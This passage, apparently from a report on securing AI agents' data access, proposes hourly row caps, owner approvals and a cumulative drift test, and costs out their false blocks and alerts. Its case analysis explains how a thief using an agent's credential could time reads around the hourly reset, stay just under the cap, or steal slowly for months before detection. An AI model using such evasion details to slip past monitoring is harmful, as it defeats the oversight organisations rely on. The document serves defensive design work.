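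3. If the total exceeds 16,000 but not 20,000, release further rows at no more than 100 a minute until the hour ends, and ask the agent's owner to approve the extra volume. If the owner approves, restore full speed up to the cap. If the owner doesn't recognise the activity, suspend the credential.
4. Otherwise, allow the read.

After each hour, for the main credential:

5. Calculate z = (volume − 10,000) / 2,000, and replace it with 3 if it is higher.
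6. Update the running total, S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.25).
7. If S exceeds 13.5, alert an analyst and leave the agent running. After the investigation, reset S to zero.

With 500 such agents, the cap would cause 0.3 false blocks in 90 days if row counts follow a bell curve. The hourly threshold would still give 16 false alarms a day, but each agent's owner would get a question only about once a month. When an agent doing legitimate work exceeds 16,000 rows in an hour, the excess averages about 570 rows, which take less than six minutes at the reduced speed. If each delay costs $5, the delays would cost about $7,300 over 90 days, compared with $2.9 million for blocks at $2,000 each. The limit of 13.5 for S gives about one false alert a day across the 500 agents, which keeps the analysts within a small budget.

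For an agent with long-tailed volumes, a cap 5 standard deviations above the average would block too often. The organisation then has to base the cap on the agent's task or on a tolerable loss, and accept that the cap may be far above ordinary use.

### The rule applied to five cases

| Case | What happens | Rows taken by the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Usually nothing, with a short slowdown about once a month | – |
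| Nightly job at 02:00 | Runs within its allowance | – |
| Job starts at 03:00 | Runs within its allowance | – |
| Sudden theft of 150,000 rows around noon | Slowdown, then a block | Less than 40,000 |
| Slow theft of 1,000 rows an hour | Alert after about 51 hours on average | About 51,000 by the alert |

On an ordinary day, the main credential reads about 240,000 rows. The cumulative test gives a false alert for this agent about once in 17 months, and the cap almost never blocks it if its volumes follow a bell curve. If the company gains customers and the agent's volume rises by 5 per cent, the cumulative test gives an alert after about nine days.

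The nightly job exceeds its allowance by chance about once in two years. Its reads do not affect the main credential's hourly total or running total, S.

A job that starts at 03:00 runs normally, because the allowance applies to the run and not to a particular hour. If the job starts after 05:00, the system holds it until the owner responds. The system also holds the job if the backup fails halfway and restarts, because the two attempts together exceed the allowance. An organisation that can't wait until morning needs someone on call to approve a restart.

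In the sudden theft, the system refuses a single request for 150,000 rows before returning any, if it can tell the size in advance. If the thief makes many small requests without pausing, the amount stolen depends on when the theft starts. A thief who starts at noon, when the count resets, can take 16,000 rows quickly and 4,000 more over the next 40 minutes before the cap blocks the credential. Starting earlier yields more. By 11:30 the agent has read about 5,000 rows in that hour, so the thief can take 11,000 at full speed, up to 3,000 more by noon and another 20,000 after the reset, or about 34,000 in all. The owner receives the first request for approval soon after the theft begins and could stop it long before the cap does. Even if the owner approves without checking, the thief gets fewer than 40,000 rows, because the cap allows 20,000 in each clock hour and the block comes in the second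 hour at the latest. A thief who stops just short of the cap every hour avoids the block, but the cumulative test then alerts an analyst within five full hours.

The largest gap in the combined rule is the job's credential, which still lets a thief take up to 335,000 rows in one night.

The slow theft never comes near the cap, and it exceeds the hourly threshold only about once a week, usually by so little that the owner would probably approve it. Only the cumulative test is likely to expose it. If the analyst finds nothing and resets S, the thief can take another 51,000 rows on average before the next alert. Analysts should be able to see an agent's earlier alerts, because two alerts in a week from an agent that should cause one every 17 months are much stronger evidence than either alert alone. A slower thief who takes 100 rows an hour would go unnoticed for about six months on average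 and get about 430,000 rows.

### Tested and untested parts

The combined rule is a proposal based on calculation, and no published experiment has tested it as a whole. The cap's limit on losses follows from arithmetic and holds for any distribution, as long as the system enforces the cap on every read. How often such a cap would block real agents is unknown.

Canale's simulation supports comparing each volume with the same hour on earlier days, but it used the comparison to help raise alerts, not to slow agents down. The cumulative test has a mathematical proof that assumes independent observations, and the formula for the detection times above also assumes a bell curve. Wu tested allowances for approved tasks, but counted facts instead of rows, and measured the overhead of the checks and which queries they accepted. The mild responses have the least evidence. AWS recommends a severity threshold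 for automatic containment but gives no false-block rates, and the delay of 100 rows a minute is only a plausible setting for this example.

Before blocking anything, an organisation can run the rules on its own logs, count how often each would have fired, and add simulated thefts to see how quickly the rules respond. It should choose the thresholds on one period and test them on a later one. When Canale did this, the combined detection systems averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alarms a day, close to the limit of ten, but each exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven test runs. If a threshold only just keeps false alarms within the limit during calibration, they will therefore often exceed it later.

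If a rule makes no false blocks in n independent tests, its true false-block rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty days of hourly data from 500 agents provide 360,000 tests, so a trial with no false blocks is compatible with up to nine in 90 days. If blocking prevented one $500,000 theft in those 90 days, it would still save money with nine false blocks, provided each cost less than about $55,000. But the uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the hours aren't fully independent and a 30-day trial contains only one month end, when many agents are busiest.
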